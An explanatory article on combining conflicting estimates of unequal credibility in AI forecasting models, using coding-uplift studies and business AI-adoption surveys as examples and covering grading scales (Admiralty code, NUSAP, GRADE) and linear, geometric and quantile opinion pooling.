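# Combining conflicting estimates of unequal credibility in models that forecast AI

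## Why forecasting models receive conflicting estimates

A model that forecasts AI turns assumptions about the present into predictions about the future, such as when AI will write software without human help or how much AI companies will earn in 2030. The model computes some of its numbers with its own equations and takes the others, called parameters, as inputs. A source is a study, survey, dataset, expert, forecasting group or other model that supplies an estimate of a parameter.

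Some parameters describe what AI can do, such as coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2x means they work twice as fast, and anything below 1x means the assistance slows them down. The AI Futures Model, which simulates when AI will take over programming and then AI research, needs a present-day value for coding uplift. Other parameters describe deployment, meaning how widely people use AI and what they pay for it. One is the yearly growth of AI companies' revenue, and estimates of it depend on the company measured. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts it at three- to fourfold for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. Over two years, the first rate multiplies revenue by 9 to 16 and the second by 100.

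Modellers have to resolve conflicts like this one because a simulation needs a single value or a probability distribution for each parameter. A distribution spreads a total probability of 100% over the values that the parameter might take. For coding uplift, a modeller might put 25% on values below 1.2x, 50% on values from 1.2x to 2.5x, and 25% on anything higher. A quantile is the value that has a given share of the probability below it, so in this invented example 1.2x is the 25% quantile and 2.5x is the 75% quantile. The 50% quantile is called the median. When using a distribution, the modeller runs the simulation thousands of times and draws a new value for each run.

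Experimenters usually report a confidence interval, which is easily mistaken for a distribution. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. It accounts for chance, such as which tasks were assigned to which group, but doesn't widen if the experimenters recruited the wrong people or timed the wrong thing.

A credibility weight is a number that sets how much a source's estimate influences the combined estimate. In the crudest scheme, a weighted average, an estimate of 1.2x with weight 0.7 and an estimate of 4x with weight 0.3 combine to 2.04x. A modeller who averages the two equally to avoid judging the sources is still choosing weights, in this case 0.5 each, which gives 2.6x.

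Forecasts can depend heavily on which estimate of coding uplift they use. In April 2026 Anthropic published a figure of about 4x for its own staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted this figure but calculated that believing it would cut his median wait for the Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. The Automated Coder is the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

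### The evidence on coding uplift

Much of the argument goes back to a small experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval +2% to +39%), which is an uplift of about 0.84x (1 divided by 1.19). The programmer and blogger Willison pointed out a second surprise, the gap between the developers' own estimates and their recorded times.

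METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. They supplied more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized each one. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. METR thinks AI sped developers up more than this by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

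Estimating uplift from logs of finished work takes fewer resources. METR used 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x across the seven staff. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. It checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and were more often too high than too low.

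The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, who estimated their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model then closed to the public, relative to working without AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average suited to multipliers) of about 4x. Anthropic reported the figure in the model's system card, the document that gives a model's test results at release. Greenblatt complained at the time that nobody outside the company could tell what the question had been. Anthropic partly answered this later in *When AI builds itself*, explaining that it had polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026 about how much more output they produced, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than the median answer of around 4x.

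Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that the figure is about 1.55x for everything employees do and 1.75x for research engineering alone, which is much lower than the staff's guess. The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, also uses a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. When METR asked the same people how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how the question was worded.

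Most newer measurements do not express uplift as a speedup factor. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. The main figure in the November edition is the share of research tasks that agents finish unaided, which rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Epoch AI, a research group, examined OpenAI's public Codex repository and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor's merged code would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours to write without AI. These measurements all point to rising uplift, but none can be used directly in a model whose input is how many times faster programmers work.

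### Different quantities

Some of these figures only appear to conflict because they measure different things. This problem is common throughout the field. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 markers of productivity, of which a single study typically uses five. The uplift estimates are no more consistent in what they measure.

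| Source | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR, two trials | Time to finish a task with AI forbidden, relative to AI allowed | 0.84x; later 1.22x and 1.04x |
| METR, transcripts | Estimated unaided time for work done with Claude Code, relative to time spent | 1.5x to 13x |
| METR, survey | Reported speed; reported value of work | 3x; 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic, staff poll | Reported output on projects staff would have done anyway | about 4x |
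| Redwood Research | How much faster all staff would have to work for the company to do equally well without AI | about 1.55x |
| OpenAI, November | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 46% |

When AI speeds up only some of a job's tasks, the whole job speeds up by less. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI and four hours in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the same day's work would take 20 hours without it, 16 of coding and 4 of meetings, so the overall speedup is 2.5x.

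Value is harder to measure than speed. People with AI agents build things they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an interactive dashboard where a plain chart would have been enough. If the dashboard would have taken a week by hand, a measure of time saved counts it as a week. In a small sample of one METR employee's code changes, work the employee would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time the changes would have taken by hand.

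Greenblatt separates further meanings of "uplift". Speeding up every employee by some factor is worth more than multiplying headcount by the same factor, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. So the same AI tools could be worth as much to a company as a 2x speedup and as much as a far larger increase in headcount. One result in OpenAI's November report fits the headcount sense. Researchers were asked what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the alternative is no agents at all, this implies that a team at 60% strength with agents matches a full team without them, an uplift of about 1.67x in headcount. That figure is calculated from answers to a hypothetical question, and it does not measure coding uplift.

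Research progress is also a separate quantity, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Greenblatt's rough formula multiplies labour speed raised to the power 0.55 by computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, 4x labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 1.75x. On these assumptions, doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3x. Anthropic estimates that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, or something like 40x. Greenblatt and Anthropic could therefore agree about coding uplift and still supply very different numbers for a model of AI research.

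### Different dates and populations

Even a well-defined quantity changes as the tools and the people change. Respondents to METR's survey put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. An estimate that was right when METR ran its first trial would be out of date for a modeller using it in late 2026.

How much developers gain from AI depends heavily on their experience with the codebase. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where the average gain was 26%. Junior developers got most of it, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable. METR's 16 volunteers were also senior developers who knew their code well. Experience with AI matters too. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day industrial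 test in which developers with an agent did not finish more tasks, work faster or produce anything that worked better than those without one. Their unfamiliarity with agents was a major factor. By contrast, the METR employee with the largest time savings kept more than two agents running at once on an average day, while colleagues ran between one and one and a half.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished 21–56% faster with AI, and others that found the opposite. These results can conflict without any of the trials being wrong. A modeller estimating the uplift at a leading AI company has hardly any controlled experiments to draw on. The staff there are unusually skilled and use models that outsiders can't get, so results from other developers may not apply to them.

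Estimates made with different methods also tend to come from different years. METR points out that, apart from its own two trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Surveys give higher estimates than experiments. Some of that gap must come from exaggeration and some from better AI, but the comparison alone can't show how much comes from each.

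### Random error

Two teams that ran the same experiment on the same kind of people in the same month would still get different answers, because each would have drawn different developers and tasks. Confidence intervals measure this variation, and METR's are wide. The -18% estimate for returning developers is based on ten people.

A rough calculation shows which of METR's differences chance could explain. It takes logarithms of the time ratios, treats the intervals as 95% intervals and the groups as independent, and compares each difference with its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The returning developers and the new recruits differ by about one standard error, which is too little to support a theory of why the returning developers did better. The first trial and the returning developers differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.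 Something did change between early and late 2025, whether the tools, the developers' skill with them, or which developers and tasks stayed in the study.

A single answer can shift the mean of a small survey. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, 16 employees reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or 2.52x. Without one answer of 700%, the mean drops to about 2.15x. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed sample size among the reasons why the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk.

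### Bias

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, which pushes every repetition of a study in the same direction. The evidence on coding uplift has strong biases in both directions, and METR's follow-up trial shows how a carefully designed study can become biased.

By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a paid METR study that would forbid it on half their tasks, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

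Randomisation can't correct for this, because the missing tasks are never randomised. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on four and make no difference to the other six. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI would speed up, only one of the remaining seven has any saving, and the experiment measures about 7%. Losing the keenest users has the same effect. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers. Its measurements had other faults too. Some people lost track of how long a task took because they did something else while the agent worked, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

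The argument also needs the premise that AI really does speed up the tasks people expect it to speed up. This wasn't obvious after the first trial. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, refitted METR's data and found a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, against 5% on the rest. This supports the premise only weakly. TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margin of error. TFD also raised the overall speedup from 6% to about 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, but this still means working only 1.25 times as fast. The exercise can't measure the gains of developers who benefit more than anyone in the sample, and those developers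 matter most to a model of AI companies.

Self-reports probably err the other way. Respondents have to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI and compare it with the real one. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Respondents may also answer an easier question than the one asked, by counting the hours that today's tasks would have taken by hand, including tasks they would never have done by hand. Anthropic tried to exclude such tasks from its poll. METR's survey also has a recruitment problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

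Two checks support the suspicion. METR's own employees, who know about the 40-point error, reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey, though they may have overcorrected. METR also reviewed the seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Anthropic found something similar when it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

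There is little evidence for how much to lower the 4x estimate from the poll of Anthropic researchers. According to METR, only its first trial has collected self-reports and experimental results on the same people and the same measure. That trial studied sixteen developers using early-2025 tools, while the researchers polled had a far better model. Still, it seems fairly clear that the estimate is too high, and 4x looks more like an upper bound than a central estimate.

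### A reliable source can be irrelevant

Reliability is how far a source can be trusted to be right about a given kind of question. Relevance is whether the source estimates the quantity the model needs. A source can have either one without the other, though it is easy to merge them into a general impression of quality.

METR's first trial is about as reliable as anything in this literature. METR randomised the tasks, the developers did real work, and the selection problem had not yet become severe. The trial is strong evidence of how early-2025 AI affected experienced developers on projects they knew well. It is weaker evidence of the uplift at a leading AI company in December 2026, because it studied different people using tools from almost two years earlier. Anthropic's poll asked the right sort of people about a much more recent model and measured roughly the right quantity, but its method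 probably exaggerates the uplift.

Benchmarks are standardised tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Anyone can rerun one and get nearly the same score, but METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but wouldn't show whether agents can make those improvements.

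A credibility weight therefore has to depend on the parameter as well as the source. The trial should get a small weight in a model of Anthropic's research in late 2026, but it would get a very large one in a study of how open-source maintainers worked in the spring of 2025.

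## Making estimates comparable and grading their sources

Before deciding which sources to trust, a modeller should check how much of their disagreement disappears once every estimate describes the same quantity. AI adoption by American firms is a good example because it is a necessary input to models of AI revenue, published figures range from under 20% to nearly 90%, and economists have already analysed several of the surveys in detail. Coding uplift is a less suitable example because few of its sources publish enough detail to convert one figure into another.

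### Four adoption rates

The official figure for business AI use comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's regularly updated copy of the results, gives 25.0% of employers for the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, uses payment records instead. Its *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI in October, more than twice the survey figure.

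*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares the Census figure with two other surveys from November 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, found that 78% of the workforce worked at firms using AI. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) reports a newer worker figure from the pollster Gallup, 52% of US employees in May 2026.

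| Source | Unit | Weighting | Question or record | Minimum that counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firm | Every employer counts once | Did the business use AI in any of its functions? | Any use in the past two weeks | 18%, December 2025; 25.0%, November 2026 |
| Ramp | Firm | Every customer counts once | Card and invoice payments | Any payment for AI in the month | 46.6%, January 2026; 56.8%, October 2026 |
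| Real-Time Population Survey | Worker | Every worker counts once | Do you use generative AI for your job? | Any use | 41%, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firm | By number of employees | Which of seven kinds of AI does the firm use? | Any one of the seven | 78%, November 2025 |

Dates are the easiest difference to deal with, because all four sources have a figure from around the end of 2025. The next difference is weighting. The Census Bureau counts a firm with three employees and a firm with 100,000 equally. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of the workforce and use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's answers by employment, which raises the rate of AI use for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%.

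That still leaves a gap of 46 points between the Census survey and the executive survey, even though they have the same unit and weighting and nearly the same date. Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts as AI. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing, and when Allen counts only text generation with large language models, their figure drops to 54%. The Census question covers every kind of AI, so the Census rate for language models alone can't be higher than 32%. The two surveys therefore differ by at least 22 points on language models, and no published adjustment removes that difference.

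The worker survey offers a way to check which of them is closer. The share of workers who use AI should not exceed the share employed at firms where somebody uses it. In the Census working paper, firms with 41% of employment reported that their workers used AI for work tasks. The worker survey also found that 41% of workers use AI. Both figures can be right only if practically everyone at those firms uses it. It seems more likely that the Census survey misses some use. Allen suggests that its respondents may still report only substantial use, after two years of answering a narrower question. In addition, 10–11% of respondents answer that they don't know. The executives may overstate use, since they are under pressure to show that their firms have adopted AI.

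The threshold for "use" can change the estimate as much as the choice of survey. In the worker survey, 41% used generative AI at work at all, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. For a model of how AI changes work, the share of workers who use it daily is probably more useful than the share who use it at all.

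Differences in question wording are harder to adjust for. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it broadened the question to any business function, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The jump varied too much by industry for a modeller to build one long series by multiplying all the older figures by 1.8. In Allen's breakdown, it was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing.

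The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". "Don't know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused this. If the analyst leaves out the "don't know" answers, the share saying "yes" rises from 27.2% to 28.1% instead of falling.

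None of this brings the Census figure near Ramp's. Even if every business that answered "don't know" in that survey used AI, the rate would be only 38%. Ramp's method should produce the lower number, since it misses firms that use only free tools. Most of the excess presumably comes from which firms become Ramp customers, and reweighting by size or industry would only partly correct for that. Payment records don't always give high figures. In JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, the 2025 cohort of new firms took six months to reach a 10% adoption rate, even though JPMorganChase keeps counting a firm as an adopter after a single AI payment.

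Sometimes a modeller needs a converted figure that nobody has published, such as an employment-weighted Census rate for autumn 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six Census surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, falling to between 21% and 24% for the size groups below 50. Weighting these rates by Allen's employment shares gives about 34%. That is probably too low, because the method applies one rate to all firms with at least 250 employees, although the very largest use AI more. The previous winter, the rate for the largest size group was around 30%, so the same method would have given a figure below the official employment-weighted rate of 32%. Multiplying the autumn all-firm average of 23% by the previous winter's ratio of employment-weighted to all-firm rates, 32 to 18, gives 41%. The true figure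 is probably between 34% and 41%, and either is a better input than 25% for a model that counts workers.

### Three grading scales

After these conversions, the modeller still has to judge how much to trust each source. Other fields have done this for decades and have developed scales for it.

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code around the Second World War, and NATO countries still use versions of it. The analyst gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the content. The letters are A (completely reliable), B (usually reliable), C (fairly reliable), D (not usually reliable), E (unreliable) and F (cannot be judged). The numbers are 1 (confirmed by other sources), 2 (probably true), 3 (possibly true), 4 (doubtful), 5 (improbable) and 6 (cannot be judged).

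Rating the source and the claim separately is useful because good sources sometimes pass on bad information. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states in its summary that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The number appears to come from Ramp, whose data describe its own customers. An analyst could fairly grade this A4, meaning an excellent source and a doubtful claim.

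Analysts struggle to keep the two ratings independent. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that most reports from US Army field exercises paired a letter with its matching number, such as B with 2. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), army officers varied widely in the probabilities they assigned to the grades.

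Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*. In two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts, they showed each analyst every combination of letter and number, some more than once, and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the two ratings conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness, because the only reason to have two scales is that their ratings can conflict. The samples were small, though, and the analysts were interpreting grades, not assigning them.

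The code also has no place for relevance. A perfectly accurate report about the wrong population could still get A1.

NUSAP does better on this. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed it in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) as a way of writing down a number together with its weaknesses. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For Anthropic's staff poll, the numeral is 4, the unit is output relative to working without AI, and the spread is the range of answers. The assessment is a judgement of how good the figure is, and here it would include Anthropic's own view that the true uplift was somewhat lower. Pedigree describes how somebody arrived at the number. Analysts score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria, of which these four are common:

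| Criterion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close the measured thing is to the wanted one | Exact measure | Good fit | Well correlated | Weakly correlated | No clear relation |
| Empirical basis | Large sample, direct measurement | Small sample, direct measurement | Indirect or modelled data | Educated guess | Crude speculation |
| Method | Best available practice | Commonly accepted | Acceptable, limited consensus | Preliminary | No discernible rigour |
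| Validation | Against independent data on the same quantity | Against independent data on a related quantity | Against data that are not independent | Weak and indirect | None |

In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment* (2005), van der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues had experts score the inputs of an energy model this way, then plotted each input's pedigree against its influence on the model's results. An input with a poor pedigree and a large influence deserves the most work. In a model of AI research, coding uplift would be an obvious candidate.

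GRADE, the standard system in medicine, rates the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, *GRADE*, 2008). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the wrong patients, treatments or outcomes), imprecision, or signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

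METR's trials of AI coding tools would start with a rating of high certainty. In modeling a leading AI company in late 2026, a reviewer would lower that rating for indirectness, because the developers worked elsewhere with older tools, and for imprecision, because the intervals are wide. The reviewer would lower the follow-up trial's rating by another level for risk of bias because of the withheld tasks. The surveys would start at low certainty, and the reviewer would lower their rating further. The rating for the whole body of evidence would probably be low or very low, which is sensible but doesn't help in choosing between 1.2x and 4x.

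People seem to apply GRADE fairly consistently. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The GRADE Approach Is Reproducible in Assessing the Quality of Evidence of Quantitative Evidence Syntheses*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored about 0.3 when they used their own judgement and about 0.7 when they used the GRADE criteria. Some of the researchers had helped to develop GRADE. The result also doesn't show that highly graded evidence is closer to the truth, because raters can agree and all be wrong.

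### From grades to weights

All of these scales are ordinal. They rank sources but don't specify how much more weight a B should get than a C. Scoring A as 5 and counting down to F as 0 would give a source that cannot be judged (F) less weight than one known to be unreliable (E). The analysts studied by Mandel and colleagues more sensibly placed "cannot be judged" between the favourable and unfavourable grades.

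To see how much the conversion matters, suppose a modeller wants the coding uplift at a leading AI company in late 2026 and has estimates of 1.22x from the returning developers in METR's follow-up and 4x from Anthropic's poll. The pedigree scores below are invented but defensible.

| Criterion | METR follow-up, 1.22x | Anthropic poll, 4x |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Empirical basis | 3 | 1 |
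| Method | 2 | 1 |
| Validation | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 |
| Product | 12 | 3 |

If weights are proportional to the sums of the scores, METR gets 0.57 and Anthropic 0.43, and the weighted average is 2.4x. If they are proportional to the products, METR gets 0.8 and Anthropic 0.2, and the average is 1.8x. Adding makes sense if a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another, while multiplying makes sense if one bad flaw can ruin an otherwise good estimate. A modeller who takes the second view further might judge each source by its lowest score, which is 1 for both, so the weights would be equal and the average would be 2.6x.

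All three answers use the same evidence and the same grades. With computing power fixed, Greenblatt's rough formula for AI research converts 1.8x into algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, and 2.4x into progress about 1.6 times as fast.

In medicine, the choice of quality scale can change which conclusion the high-quality trials support. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-Analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) used 25 published scales to grade 17 trials comparing two forms of the blood thinner heparin. The newer form was better only in the low-quality trials according to six of the scales, and only in the high-quality trials according to seven others.

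Grades can also be used to widen an estimate's uncertainty instead of lowering its weight. The ecoinvent database, which supplies environmental data on industrial processes, does this with its own pedigree matrix. Each poor score for reliability, age or location widens the range around a number by a set factor. Experts originally chose these factors by judgement, so converting grades into numbers was still subjective, but the factors can be tested against data. Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2016) set out to estimate them from data in *Empirically Based Uncertainty Factors for the Pedigree Matrix in ecoinvent*.

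Weighting also corrects poorly for a bias whose direction is known. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated, giving their answer a weight of 0.2 still lets a fifth of the exaggeration into the average. If the modeller has any basis for estimating the size of the exaggeration, it is better to lower the 4x first and then weight the adjusted figure. When sources have track records, scoring them on questions with known answers can replace the conversion. Sources on coding uplift have hardly any track records, so a modeller should at least run the forecast under several conversions and report how much it changes.

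### Interested sources

Many of the best-placed sources on AI sell it, invest in it or advise on it. The best evidence on how such interests affect results comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies. The sponsored studies looked no worse on most standard checks for bias, so a modeller who grades only design and method could miss the problem.

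The adoption figures show a similar pattern, though here the sample often explains it. Goldman Sachs reports that 86% of small businesses in its survey use AI, but it surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own business training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, reports nearly nine in ten, but Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. These samples would give high figures even if the surveyors were neutral.

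Ramp was partly right. Its *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) argued that the old Census question missed a great deal of AI use, and the jump after the bureau broadened the question supports this. Ramp's payment records are probably excellent too, but its commentary needs more caution. In June, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) stated that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Four months later, Ramp's own index stood at 56.8% and had grown by one percentage point in a month, a pace that would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%. The Admiralty code rates sources and claims separately, so Ramp can be rated B as a source, with perhaps a 2 for the payment data and a 5 for the claim about approaching 100%.

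AI laboratories need the same treatment. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see how their staff work with unreleased models, so a modeller who excludes them for having an interest is left with evidence from outsiders using older tools. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a high uplift figure helps to sell coding agents but gives regulators a reason to worry about AI that speeds up its own development. When a company publishes information that weakens its own headline claim, as Anthropic did with its poll, that information deserves more trust than the claim.

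Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that progress in modelling AI risks will depend partly on independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. For coding uplift, a laboratory could publish the poll's exact wording and the anonymised answers, and confidentially show outside evaluators a sample of the underlying work. The best option would be for an outside group to randomise access to AI among the laboratory's engineers, if enough of them would agree to work without it.

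## Pooling probability distributions

Averaging METR's 1.22x with Anthropic's 4x gives 1.8x or 2.4x, depending on the weights, but neither result shows how far apart the two sources were. If each source supplies a probability distribution, or enough information to construct one, the modeller can instead combine the whole distributions, which statisticians call pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew survey the main methods in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) and find that none works for every occasion. The choice of method depends largely on why the sources disagree.

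### Three methods on one pair of forecasts

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities that the sources assign. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace it to a 1961 proposal by Stone. For a yes/no event, with weights w that add up to 1, it is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric pool is a weighted geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

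p/(1 − p) = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ

Suppose two equally weighted sources give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%. The linear pool is 30%. The odds are 1:9 and 1:1. Their geometric mean is 1:3, so the geometric pool is 25%.

A quantity such as coding uplift can take many values, so each source supplies a curve. Let F(x) be the probability that the uplift is at most x, and let f(x) be the density, the height of the familiar bell-shaped curve at x. For two sources, the linear pool averages the probabilities at each value:

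F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x)

The geometric pool multiplies the densities, then divides by a constant Z so that the total probability is 100%:

f(x) = f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ / Z

A third method, quantile averaging, averages the values at each probability. If Q(u) is the quantile at probability u, then

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u)

so the combined median, for example, is the weighted average of the sources' medians.

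Now take one forecast that coding uplift is about 1x and another that it is about 3x, which is roughly the gap between METR's trials and its survey. Give both forecasts a normal distribution, with standard deviations of 0.25 for the low one and 0.5 for the high one. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) uses the same two curves to compare linear pooling with quantile averaging. Equal weights produce these results:

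| | Mean | Standard deviation | Below 1.5x | 1.5x to 2.5x | Above 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | 1x | 0.25 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| High forecast | 3x | 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| Linear pool | 2x | 1.08 | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| Geometric pool | 1.4x | 0.32 | 62% | 38% | under 0.1% |
| Quantile averaging | 2x | 0.375 | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The linear pool has two peaks, at 1x and 3x, with little between them. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the sources' variances plus the variance of their means (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023, *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*). Here that is 0.16 plus 1, so about 86% of the pool's variance comes from the disagreement between the sources' means.

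Quantile averaging combines the two curves into one with a single peak at 2x. The result has the same mean as the linear pool and never has a larger variance. If both curves are normal, its standard deviation is the average of theirs.

The geometric pool gives a value high probability only if both forecasts do. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a logical "and", and the linear pool to an "or". With normal curves, each source's influence on the pooled mean is proportional to its credibility weight divided by its variance. The two credibility weights are equal, but the low forecast has a quarter of the high forecast's variance, so the pooled mean of 1.4x is four times closer to the low forecast than to the high one. An overconfident source therefore has more influence than its credibility weight suggests.

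The geometric pool is meant to concentrate probability where the sources' distributions overlap, but these two barely overlap. It puts 62% of the probability below 1.5x, where the high forecast put 0.1%. If either source gives a range a probability of exactly zero, the pool does too, whatever the other source's estimate. This can happen by accident when a modeller turns a small survey into a histogram and nobody's answer falls in one of the bins.

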